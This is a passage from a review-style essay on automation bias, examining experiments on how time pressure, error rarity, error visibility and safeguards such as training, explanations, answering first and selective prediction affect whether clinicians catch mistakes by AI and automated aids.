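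A 2021 experiment on airport luggage, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found that accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high, mostly because participants missed more targets. But rushed people also miss more without an aid, so the fall in accuracy does not show that they relied on the aid more. Showing that would require errors to rise more under time pressure when the aid is wrong than when there is no aid.

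Other studies have found effects in opposite directions. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and others in which people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less.

Time pressure may reduce reliance on an aid because the aid takes time to use. A person with only a few seconds to inspect an image may not want to use one of them to read a recommendation. A language model's page of reasoning takes much longer to read than a single number, so a busy clinician might skip it entirely. Or she might read only the conclusion and miss an error that the reasoning could have revealed. The effect of time pressure therefore depends partly on whether accepting the aid's answer is quicker than ignoring it.

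### Why monitoring suffers more clearly

These results conflict less than they seem to, because monitoring a system and judging its advice make different demands. In the gauge experiments, a participant who looked away for ten seconds lost the chance to catch the failure. A wrong prescription or a drafted reply stays on the screen until the clinician deals with it, so she can finish something else first and then give it her full attention if she has time.

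Explicit advice also draws attention. Lyell's students opened the relevant reference in about half of the cases with a false alarm, but in only 15% of those where the software failed to warn them. Missing such a failure is more like missing a faulty gauge, so a heavier workload might increase omission errors more than commission errors. The prescribing experiment did not show this, but it was a poor test because so many students already missed the dangerous prescription in the short scenarios.

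In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found automation bias even when people had only one task. These tasks typically involved diagnosis and made the aid's output difficult to check. Lyell and Coiera conclude that the mental demands of the decision matter, whether or not the person is doing anything else. A complicated diagnosis might take as much attention as operating a joystick while monitoring a fuel gauge.

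The explanation based on the effort of checking fits these single-task results at least as well, because a complicated check takes longer (higher *c*) and is less likely to find the error (lower *d*). The review doesn't show which explanation is right, especially since few of the studies it covers reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Competing tasks made people worse at noticing failed gauges, even though checking a gauge took only a glance. The prescribing students had no competing task, yet they checked much less when they had alerts. Extra workload may have changed their errors so little because the alerts had already led most of them to stop checking.

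Workload could still plausibly have a modest effect on clinicians who judge AI advice. In the pathology experiment, participants relied more on the advice under time pressure, and in the prescribing experiment, they read less per medicine when the list was longer. But neither experiment found that workload made people follow wrong advice more often, and neither was large enough to rule out a moderate increase.

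### The length of a clinical shift

None of these experiments ran long enough to test the claim in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people catch fewer errors at the end of a shift. At the median speeds, Lyell's students needed about half an hour for all nine scenarios, and Goddard's experiment took 20 to 30 minutes. The gauge experiments ran for two hours in total, in half-hour sessions.

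A shift also combines pressures that these experiments tested separately or not at all. A doctor in her tenth hour may be tired, behind schedule and keeping track of several patients' problems. The prescribing students had one interruption in a scenario and then returned to the same screen. They did not have to decide whether a call about another patient was more urgent than finishing a check.

Real work could also make people more careful. Mistakes in the experiments harmed nobody, but a doctor who misses a dangerous prescription may injure a patient and face an investigation. These consequences raise *L* in the cost account and make checking more worthwhile. So we can't assume that error rates would be higher on a busy ward than in a quiet experiment, although they could be.

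Researchers could measure the effect of a shift by planting errors of similar difficulty at its beginning and end and comparing how often the same clinicians catch them. But by the end, the clinicians would also have seen many more of the aid's outputs. If most were correct, they might check less because they trust the aid more, not because they are tired. Researchers could separate fatigue from growing trust by using clinicians who already know the aid well and randomly assigning some of them to review the same cases after a rest.

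## Experiments that vary how visible and how rare the error is

A clinician with plenty of time can still miss an error that is hard to see or that she no longer expects. Researchers who plant an error choose what it looks like and how many correct outputs surround it, and both choices affect how often clinicians catch it.

Error visibility, which researchers call salience, is how easily a person can notice an error from what is in front of her. It has several parts that a tester can set separately. Suppose an AI drafts discharge letters and the tester wants to plant an error in the list of medicines:

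| What the tester sets | Easier to catch | Harder to catch |
|---|---|---|
| How implausible the output looks | A dose 100 times the usual one | A usual dose, but not this patient's |
| Where the contradicting evidence is | In a chart next to the draft | In another system |
| How many steps a check takes | Comparing two lists | Comparing the list with a kidney test and a dosing table |
| Whether the error adds or omits something | A medicine the patient does not take | No mention of a medicine the patient does take |

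Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested a language model rather than people and found that it caught more planted errors when it could make more checks. The model reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures, one of which was wrong, and could look up only a limited number of lines in the companies' accounts. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup raised detection by 32 percentage points and each later one by about eight or nine, because the model's first choice was the wrong figure about twice as often as a random choice would have been.

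### Obvious errors and plausible ones

Obvious errors are easier to catch, but they also change how people treat the aid afterwards. In two experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), participants searched for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either the easy trials or the difficult ones. In the second, it made mistakes on only the difficult trials or on both kinds. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, and their overall performance was worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

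The participants seem to have inferred that an aid that fails at something simple can't be good at something hard. This is often a reasonable inference about a colleague but can be a poor one about software, since a language model might misspell a medicine in a letter that correctly identifies a rare disease. The inference also matters for test design, because participants who notice one absurd error among several subtle ones will probably check everything else more carefully and catch more of the subtle errors than they otherwise would.

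A large AI error is not always obvious. If an AI confidently reports "no pneumonia" when pneumonia is present, the error is obvious only to a clinician who can see the pneumonia. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* groups readings by how far the AI's estimated probability of a finding was from the truth. It reports that AI assistance improved performance by about 0.7 points on the researchers' measure when the AI was off by less than 20 points, and worsened it by about 17 when the AI was off by more than 80. The radiologists evidently did not dismiss all of the extreme errors. But the result doesn't show that they found those errors harder to notice, because anyone who shifts their estimate partway towards the AI's will shift it further when the AI is further off.

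Plausible errors can also mislead people in cases they find ambiguous. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians sorted plaques in the neck arteries into types with and without a language model's help. Junior physicians were right without the model and wrong with it in 33 of 800 readings. In at least 22 of the 33, the type they chose with the model was next to the correct one. Even without advice, physicians are more likely to change their minds about borderline cases, so the model may not have caused all 33 errors.

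### False alarms and missed warnings

In the experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the prescribing students were far less likely to look up a medicine when the software failed to warn them than when it raised a false alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found nearly the opposite pattern when people knew what kind of failure to expect.

Their 32 students steered a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for faults. Reading the gauge took some arithmetic, because the permitted range changed on every trial. One group had no aid, and the others had a voice alert. Over 80 trials, one version of the alert made no mistakes, one raised 32 false alarms but missed no faults, and one missed 32 of the 40 faults but raised no false alarms. The researchers told participants whether their alert was reliable and, if not, whether it tended towards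 false alarms or misses.

Participants went along with 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the missed faults. Those whose alert missed faults had good reason to watch the gauge, because a silent alert did not reliably mean that all was well. Each fault also stayed on the gauge for at least 18 seconds. A prescribing student, by contrast, had to work out which of several medicines was dangerous, with nothing on the screen to single it out. Missed warnings may therefore be hard to catch mainly when users have no reason to suspect them.

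The false alarms hurt performance more overall. Participants who received them were worse at telling faults from normal readings than either those whose alert missed faults or those with no alert. While the alert was silent, they also steered less accurately than participants with a perfect alert, which suggests that they were watching the gauge without being prompted. Each group had only seven or eight people, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

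Researchers call acting on an aid's warning "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both. A test with many false alarms may therefore make participants trust the aid's silence less, and so catch more of the problems the aid misses than they would at work.

### Evidence that people see but do not use

Making the contradicting evidence visible does not always stop people from accepting wrong advice. Many students in Manzey's experiments opened every reading they needed and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, in which an aid indicated to pilots whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. When the aid was wrong, the pilots made worse decisions than without it, even though the aircraft's movements contradicted it. Their decisions suffered more when the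 aid also recommended what to do.

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis can vary widely even in similar tasks. In two 2008 experiments by Bahner and colleagues, also with a simulated life-support system, 21% followed it in one and 75% in the other. Few of the people who had checked everything made the error, unlike in Manzey's later experiments. A single catch rate therefore depends as much on the details of the test as on the people who took it.

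Physicians may also get evidence against an aid one patient at a time. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from such evidence. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

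The labels did not predict recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

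| Experiment | Measure | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug worked | Share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Drug worked | Average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Drug did nothing | Share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Drug did nothing | Average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The two groups of patients were identical apart from the label, so the label must have caused the gaps between them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about ten fewer "low sensitivity" patients than "high sensitivity" ones, which led to about five fewer recoveries. Physicians' views of the AI's reliability had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug.

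The physicians' own decisions helped hide the error. In the first experiment, they gave an effective drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who compared the groups without separating treated from untreated patients would have concluded that the AI was right. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment both groups recovered equally often and the gap in ratings was just as large.

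Some physicians may also have understood the question differently and reported the share of treated patients who got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. In practice, that mistake makes a useless drug look effective. Ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70 in both experiments, matching the 70% of treated patients who recovered. But the misunderstanding doesn't explain the lower ratings for "low sensitivity" patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

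It is harder to say whether the physicians were unreasonable. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With so few patients, the recovery rates of two identical groups can easily differ by up to 28 percentage points by chance, so the outcomes one physician saw could not rule out a difference as large as the 18.5-point gap in the ratings. The researchers also did not ask for ratings before the first patient, so the physicians may have started with a wider gap and partly corrected it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the classification could be sensible when the disease and drug are unfamiliar, but argue that the ratings should still have followed the outcomes more closely.

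Physicians in these experiments could not find the error in any single patient's case, only by comparing dozens of outcomes. The same would be true of a real aid that slightly overstates the risk for one group of patients. Staff who check its outputs one by one might find nothing wrong.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

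Kunar describes two main explanations. People stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Both can be sensible. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as likely to appear on a mammogram with cancer as on one without. If half of the mammograms show cancer, the shadow means cancer 91% of the time, but if only one in a hundred does, that falls to 9%. Demanding stronger evidence also leads people to dismiss more of the real cancers, however.

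Habit also contributes to missed errors. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, trained 24 people to look for a cancer pasted into normal mammograms. When cancers appeared in 2% of images, participants initially missed 18.5% of them, but 10.2% after they could correct accidental key presses. When half of the images contained a cancer, they missed 0.7% after corrections. A reviewer who approves hundreds of correct AI drafts might similarly press "approve" before registering what she saw.

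The effect may be stronger for even rarer targets. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players in their data found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items were different objects, though, so some may also have been harder to recognise.

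The best evidence from medical images comes from a hospital's breast-screening service, where Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms, half of which had cancer, in a laboratory session and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in screening, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them.

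The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no other patients waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is plausible, but some of the 18-point gap could still be due to the pressures of ordinary work.

Other studies of medical images have found little or no effect, partly because they measured different things. In 2003, Gur and colleagues varied how common abnormalities were and found hardly any change in how well readers could separate abnormal images from normal ones. Readers can keep that ability and still miss more cancers if they become more reluctant to report what they see. The researchers reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted in a way that fits this explanation.

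### Rare targets and an unreliable aid

An aid's silence can make the low-prevalence effect worse. In another experiment by Kunar and colleagues, 24 people searched for a pasted cancer with the help of a red box that usually marked it. They missed the following shares of cancers:

| What the aid did | Missed when half of the images had cancer | Missed when 2% did |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
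| Marked the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Marked nothing | 1.7% | 25.8% |

Participants found nearly all the cancers that the aid failed to mark when cancers were common, but missed about a quarter of them when cancers were rare. That is two and a half times the 10.2% that people missed without an aid in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and those with the aid searched 5,000 images instead of 1,000.

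The pattern disappeared when participants had to look for several kinds of masses. When the aid marked the wrong place, they missed about a quarter of the cancers whether masses were common or rare. But they also reported masses in 27% to 47% of the normal images, so they had evidently not become cautious. Radiologists recall far fewer healthy patients, so in this respect they are probably more like the participants in the simpler experiment.

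These experiments varied how often a cancer appeared, not how often an aid was wrong. The effect probably applies to wrong advice too, because a person who reviews AI outputs is also searching for a rare target, the error. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites supporting research in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when it failed more often, although they still did worse than people working by hand. Parasuraman's gauge experiment found no significant effect of the failure rate, but its groups were small.

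The order of errors matters as well as their frequency. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether that failure was the first or second they had seen. Failures changed people's trust and checking more than correct recommendations did. This fits Manzey's second experiment, in which students who had already seen the aid fail were less likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. The two papers share authors and much of their design, so they may not be independent evidence.

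If one failure makes people more careful, the first failure after a long run of correct advice is the most dangerous. With a very reliable aid, most failures come after such a run, when the extra care prompted by the previous failure may have worn off. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure how quickly that care fades.

### Planted error rates and real ones

Clinical experiments plant errors far more often than a good aid would make them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites an estimate that an aid may do more harm than good once its reliability falls below 70% to 75%. By that standard, the flawed aids in Qazi's trial and Dratsch's mammography experiment would have been of little use.

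| Test or aid | Share of outputs wrong | Average number of correct outputs between errors | Outputs needed to observe 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi's trial (3 of 6) | 50% | 1 | 200 |
| Dratsch's experiment (12 of 40) | 30% | 2.3 | 333 |
| Biro's drafted replies (4 of 18) | 22% | 3.5 | 450 |
| An aid that errs once in 100 outputs | 1% | 99 | 10,000 |
| An aid that errs once in 1,000 outputs | 0.1% | 999 | 100,000 |

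Catch rates measured in these experiments are probably higher than those in practice, because participants meet errors often enough to stay alert, while clinicians at work are reassured by many correct outputs. When errors are rare, each check is also less likely to find one, so even a clinician who knows the true error rate has reason to check less.

A clinician may overestimate an aid's reliability because she counts only the errors she notices. Suppose she reviews 30 outputs a day from an aid that errs once in 1,000, and notices a third of its errors. She will meet an error about every 33 working days but notice one only every 100, so the aid will seem to err a third as often as it does. If this leads her to check less, she will notice even fewer errors and trust the aid more.

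The hospital study gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. The radiologists found 88% of the cancers in the laboratory and 70% in the clinic, so the odds of finding a cancer were about three times as high in the laboratory. If the same odds ratio applied to errors, staff who catch half of them in a test would catch only about a quarter at work. But this extrapolates from one study of cancers to a different kind of target.

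A high rate of planted errors could inflate the catch rate less in experiments that don't tell participants when the aid was wrong, because they can learn that it is unreliable only from the errors they notice. The physicians in Biro's study missed most of the errors and nearly all still trusted the AI afterwards, so the high error rate can't have kept them very alert. Such experiments may still overstate the catch rate at work, where months of mostly correct outputs could make clinicians less careful.

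A stronger objection is that planted cases may be harder than natural ones. Testers have good reason to avoid absurd errors, since everyone would catch them. Alberdi and colleagues selected cancers that their detection tool had missed, and some of the cancers in the hospital study came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal. If a real aid often makes absurd mistakes, clinicians could catch a larger share of its errors than they do in a test.

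For some aids, however, natural errors are at least as hard to catch as planted ones. The same cases are often hard for both software and people, as they were in the PulmoFoundation trial and the CORA experiment, so the clinician may be least able to help when the aid fails. A planted error, by contrast, usually contradicts evidence the tester knows is available.

The difficulty of planted errors could bias a catch rate up or down, depending on the aid, while their frequency probably biases it upwards. A tester can reduce the first bias by planting errors that the same aid has actually made. To measure the second, the tester has to show people equally difficult errors at two rates, which takes a long time when one rate is realistically low. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to place 50 cancers, even with 14 radiologists sharing the work.

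## Training, prompts, explanations and second readers

A useful safeguard against automation bias makes people reject more wrong advice without making them reject more correct advice. Researchers have tried training users, pairing them with a colleague, and changing the aid so that it explains its advice, shows the advice only after the user has answered, or warns that the advice may be wrong.

### A second crew member, a reminder and training about the bias

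The experiment with 144 students in Skitka's NASA report tested three of these measures at once. Forty-eight students flew the simulated flights alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

Before the flights, some students were told that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and others were told that they must. The rest also had to check, and were taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the students, the aid added the word "Verify" to every directive.

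| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 | 64% |
| Told they must check | 3.31 | 55% |
| Told they must check, and taught about the bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Only teaching students about the bias had a significant effect, cutting commission errors by about a third. None of the measures reduced omission errors, although the students who learned about the bias had been told to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent. Unlike a wrong directive, a missing one gives people no cue to remember their training.

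The instruction to check may still have helped a little. If the three groups were equal in size, the rough 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from 1.5 fewer commission errors to 0.4 more. The "Verify" prompt was less likely to work because it appeared with both correct and wrong directives, so it didn't indicate which ones to check.

The result for pairs is more surprising. Overall, crews followed 54% of the wrong directives. If two students each had a 54% chance of following a wrong directive, checked it independently, and could each stop the other's mistake, a pair would follow only about 29%. An improvement that large would almost certainly have shown up with 48 crews of each kind. But the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic, and both students saw the aid's message on the same screen, so their checks were far from independent. A second clinician's check would have the same weakness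 if she saw the AI's output and her colleague's decision before forming her own view.

Professional pilots flying in pairs also made these errors in a related NASA simulation. The simulation didn't include pilots flying alone, so it can't show whether having a colleague helped.

Skitka does not report separately how often each group followed correct directives, so the trained students may also have ignored more of them. They began flying after a five-minute practice session, while the training was still fresh.

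Other evidence suggests that instructions alone offer weak protection. The medical students in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* were told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should "always double check" with the drug reference. With faulty alerts, they still made each kind of error in well over half of the scenarios. All of them received this instruction, so the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

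The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, since Skitka's best-trained group still followed 43% of the wrong directives. But a one-third reduction from a short briefing is still useful if it lasts.

### Accountability and the patient's record

Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Accountability could increase automation bias if people expect more blame for overriding an aid than for following it. For example, a radiologist who misses a cancer that the AI flagged may be harder to defend in court than one who misses a cancer that the AI also missed.

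Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this by telling radiologists either that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file or that they would be deleted. The radiologists decided whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. They read the same X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with what they believed were different AI programs. In fact, the researchers had chosen the AI results and made 12 of them wrong. In one of the sessions where the results would be kept, they also included a box around any area marked abnormal.

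| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "normal" | Unneeded follow-up when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results led to many more errors in every condition. Deleting the results reduced unneeded follow-up by 5.5 percentage points, which was statistically significant, and missed cancers by 6.3 points, which was not. Neither difference is reliable, because Bernstein and colleagues analysed only five radiologists, after excluding a sixth who had seen through the cover story. Each of the five judged eight false alarms per condition, or 40 in total, so 5.5 points corresponds to about two decisions.

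The box seemed to help more with cancers the AI missed, but this result is hard to interpret. The AI drew no box when it said "normal", so no box could have pointed to these cancers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved effort that the radiologists could put into the unmarked ones. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the same 90 images for the fourth time, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

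When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate in all three AI conditions than without AI, and they found more cancers with the box than without it, so the box did not keep them from benefiting from correct advice. The researchers note that participants often read the images on days set aside for research or administration, so they were probably less tired than on a clinical shift.

Even if deleting the AI's results reduces deference, a hospital that keeps no record of them can't later work out which errors the AI caused. It could instead keep the results and tell clinicians that it will review mistaken agreement with the AI as seriously as mistaken disagreement.

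### Letting trainees see the aid fail

People may learn more from watching an aid fail than from hearing that it can. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this with the simulated life-support system, and their experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart of a reliance drill. The aid in that simulation raises an alarm when something breaks and diagnoses the fault.

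In an experiment reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, some trainees received wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that the aid could fail. The first group later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis. However, they did not look at the system any more often than the second group when the aid reported no fault.

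More checking does not necessarily reduce errors. Only about a fifth of the trainees in that experiment followed the wrong diagnosis in the final test, so the training had few errors to prevent. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about complacency than about commission errors.

Bahner and colleagues then tested the reverse case, in which the aid failed to raise an alarm. Of the 23 engineering students they analysed, about half practised with an aid that missed two of ten faults. These students had to record every fault themselves, and after each 20-minute practice unit the experimenter told them how many they had detected. The others received the same warning about possible failures but practised with an aid that made no mistakes.

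All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| What the aid did | Error rate after only a warning | Error rate after practising with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% | 18% |
| Missed a fault for the second time | 22% | 18% |
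| Gave a wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practising with missed alarms greatly reduced omission errors the first time the aid missed a fault, but did not reduce commission errors. Students who had this practice opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid reported no fault, compared with about 14 in the other group. But when the aid gave a diagnosis, both groups opened only about 60% of the readings they needed to check it.

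At the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the trained ones, because they had now experienced a failure too. Training therefore mainly let students experience their first failure in practice instead of on the job. That could still be valuable in a hospital, where the first failure may injure a patient.

A wrong diagnosis during practice might reduce commission errors in the same way. In Manzey's experiment with 88 students, one wrong diagnosis made students less likely to accept a later one, although the first came at the start of the working session rather than in training. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, evidently describes the same experiment and gives more detail about what happened between the failures.

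Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who had not seen one. The extra checking did not take significantly longer. The early failure sharply reduced students' trust in the aid. Their trust then recovered slowly, but had not reached the other group's level by the next failure.

These students had to control the damaged system by hand until they found the right repair, so they felt the consequences of a wrong diagnosis immediately. A clinician who learns from an email that she missed a planted error might take the mistake less seriously.

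The effect may also fade. Two of the 22 students who saw 20 correct diagnoses before the next wrong one accepted it, compared with none of the 22 who saw only five, but that difference could easily be chance. Reichenbach and colleagues tested everyone within about two hours of the early failure, and Bahner's students took their test the same day they practised with the aid. These experiments therefore can't show whether the benefit would last for weeks, which matters as much for drills as for phishing training.

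The students in both experiments had other work to do, such as recording a reading every minute, so the benefit does not depend on having only one task. The researchers did not vary that workload. They reported readings and errors but not how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, though a student who opened all the readings would usually have confirmed a correct diagnosis.

### Showing why the AI reached its answer

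Developers often propose explanations as a safeguard because they expect a clinician who sees bad reasons to reject a bad answer. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, in 13 US states. Each read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

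The clinicians diagnosed two cases alone and six with AI predictions. The predictions came from a standard model for three of the six cases and, for the other three, from a systematically biased model that consistently erred for a certain kind of patient. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
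|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Changes are relative to the clinicians' 73% accuracy without AI. Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about 2 percentage points, but this reduction was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points more harm to 7.2 points less, so the study rules out explanations as a complete remedy but not as a useful partial one.

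University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations clearly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. One possible reason they didn't help is that a highlighted patch shows which part of the image the model used, but not which feature in it. Ribs lie over the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a clinician could mistake a highlight caused by low bone density for a sign of a problem in the lung behind it.

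Accuracy with the standard model was slightly higher with explanations, so there was no sign that they made clinicians reject more good advice. If these averages are right, explanations would help overall. Without them, the AI would do more harm than good once the bias affected about 20% of patients, compared with about 33% with them. But both improvements in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, so the difference between 20% and 33% could be too.

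*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a highlighted image. The difference between the last two was not significant. These averages include both right and wrong AI predictions, so they don't show whether the highlighting helped the surgeons catch errors.

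Highlighted images are a limited form of explanation. A language model can give reasons in words, but these can also mislead, as some of the cited passages did in the CORA experiment.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Clinicians who answer before seeing the AI's advice have to examine the case themselves, without the advice directing their attention. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight gave provisional diagnoses, then saw the results and could revise their answers.

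The researchers compared accuracy on the findings that they expected radiologists to agree on most:

| AI result | Saw the AI immediately | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 62% correct | 66% correct |
| Correct | 96% correct | 94% correct |

Answering first was associated with accuracy 4 points higher when the AI was wrong and 2 points lower when it was right. With these figures, answering first would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. The AI was 94% accurate across all 33 findings, and at that rate answering first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. Both differences are imprecise because there were so few radiologists.

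The radiologists who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and revised only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. The dermatologists in Küper's experiment also answered first, and they kept nine in ten of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice. Answering first protects people from bad advice partly because it makes them less willing to take any advice.

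The AI's warning flags provide the clearest evidence that it influenced the other group. The software flagged a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%, so committing to an answer weakened the flag's influence but didn't remove it.

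The effect was also weaker for critical findings, which needed urgent care. The AI's flags made the two groups differ by only 2 points on these, compared with 11 on non-critical findings, perhaps because all the radiologists looked harder for critical problems. If so, requiring an early answer would help least with the most dangerous errors.

Under a heavy workload, this measure might also become a formality, because clinicians who have to enter an answer before seeing the AI's could type a quick guess. The trainee teachers who resisted misleading advice after committing to a judgment, and the radiologists in *Who Goes First?*, were taking part in experiments and had less reason to rush. A hospital could check for quick guesses by comparing clinicians' first answers with the answers they give when no AI is available.

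### Hiding or flagging doubtful advice

Users would not need to distrust all of an aid's outputs if they knew which ones were doubtful. One approach is selective prediction, in which the software withholds outputs that are likely to be wrong and leaves the user to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 259 clinicians who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure.

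Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI made at least one prediction that the researchers classed as potentially harmful. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. The other group saw the same predictions, except that a message saying the model "defers to you" replaced each potentially harmful one.

On the decisions where the AI was likely to mislead, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions restored only part of the lost accuracy. With the predictions withheld, clinicians also failed to give a needed treatment (a false negative) significantly more often than they did without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before.

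The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction meant nothing about whether the patient had the condition, but they may still have treated it as a negative result. Or a visible prediction of heart failure might have convinced them that they had found the problem, so they looked less carefully for pneumonia. In either case, withholding a prediction is not equivalent to providing no AI aid.

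Jabbour and colleagues tested this approach under unusually favourable conditions. They used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, whereas a real system would have to estimate which ones were wrong. As a result, the software withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were correct.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) kept the advice visible and added a two-part warning. The trial followed the pattern of Qazi's first, with 72 physicians trained to use AI and six vignettes, three of which came with planted errors. An "accuracy anchor" gave physicians a realistic figure for the AI's accuracy, and a traffic-light rating derived from three other AI models showed how far to trust each recommendation. Physicians who received the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

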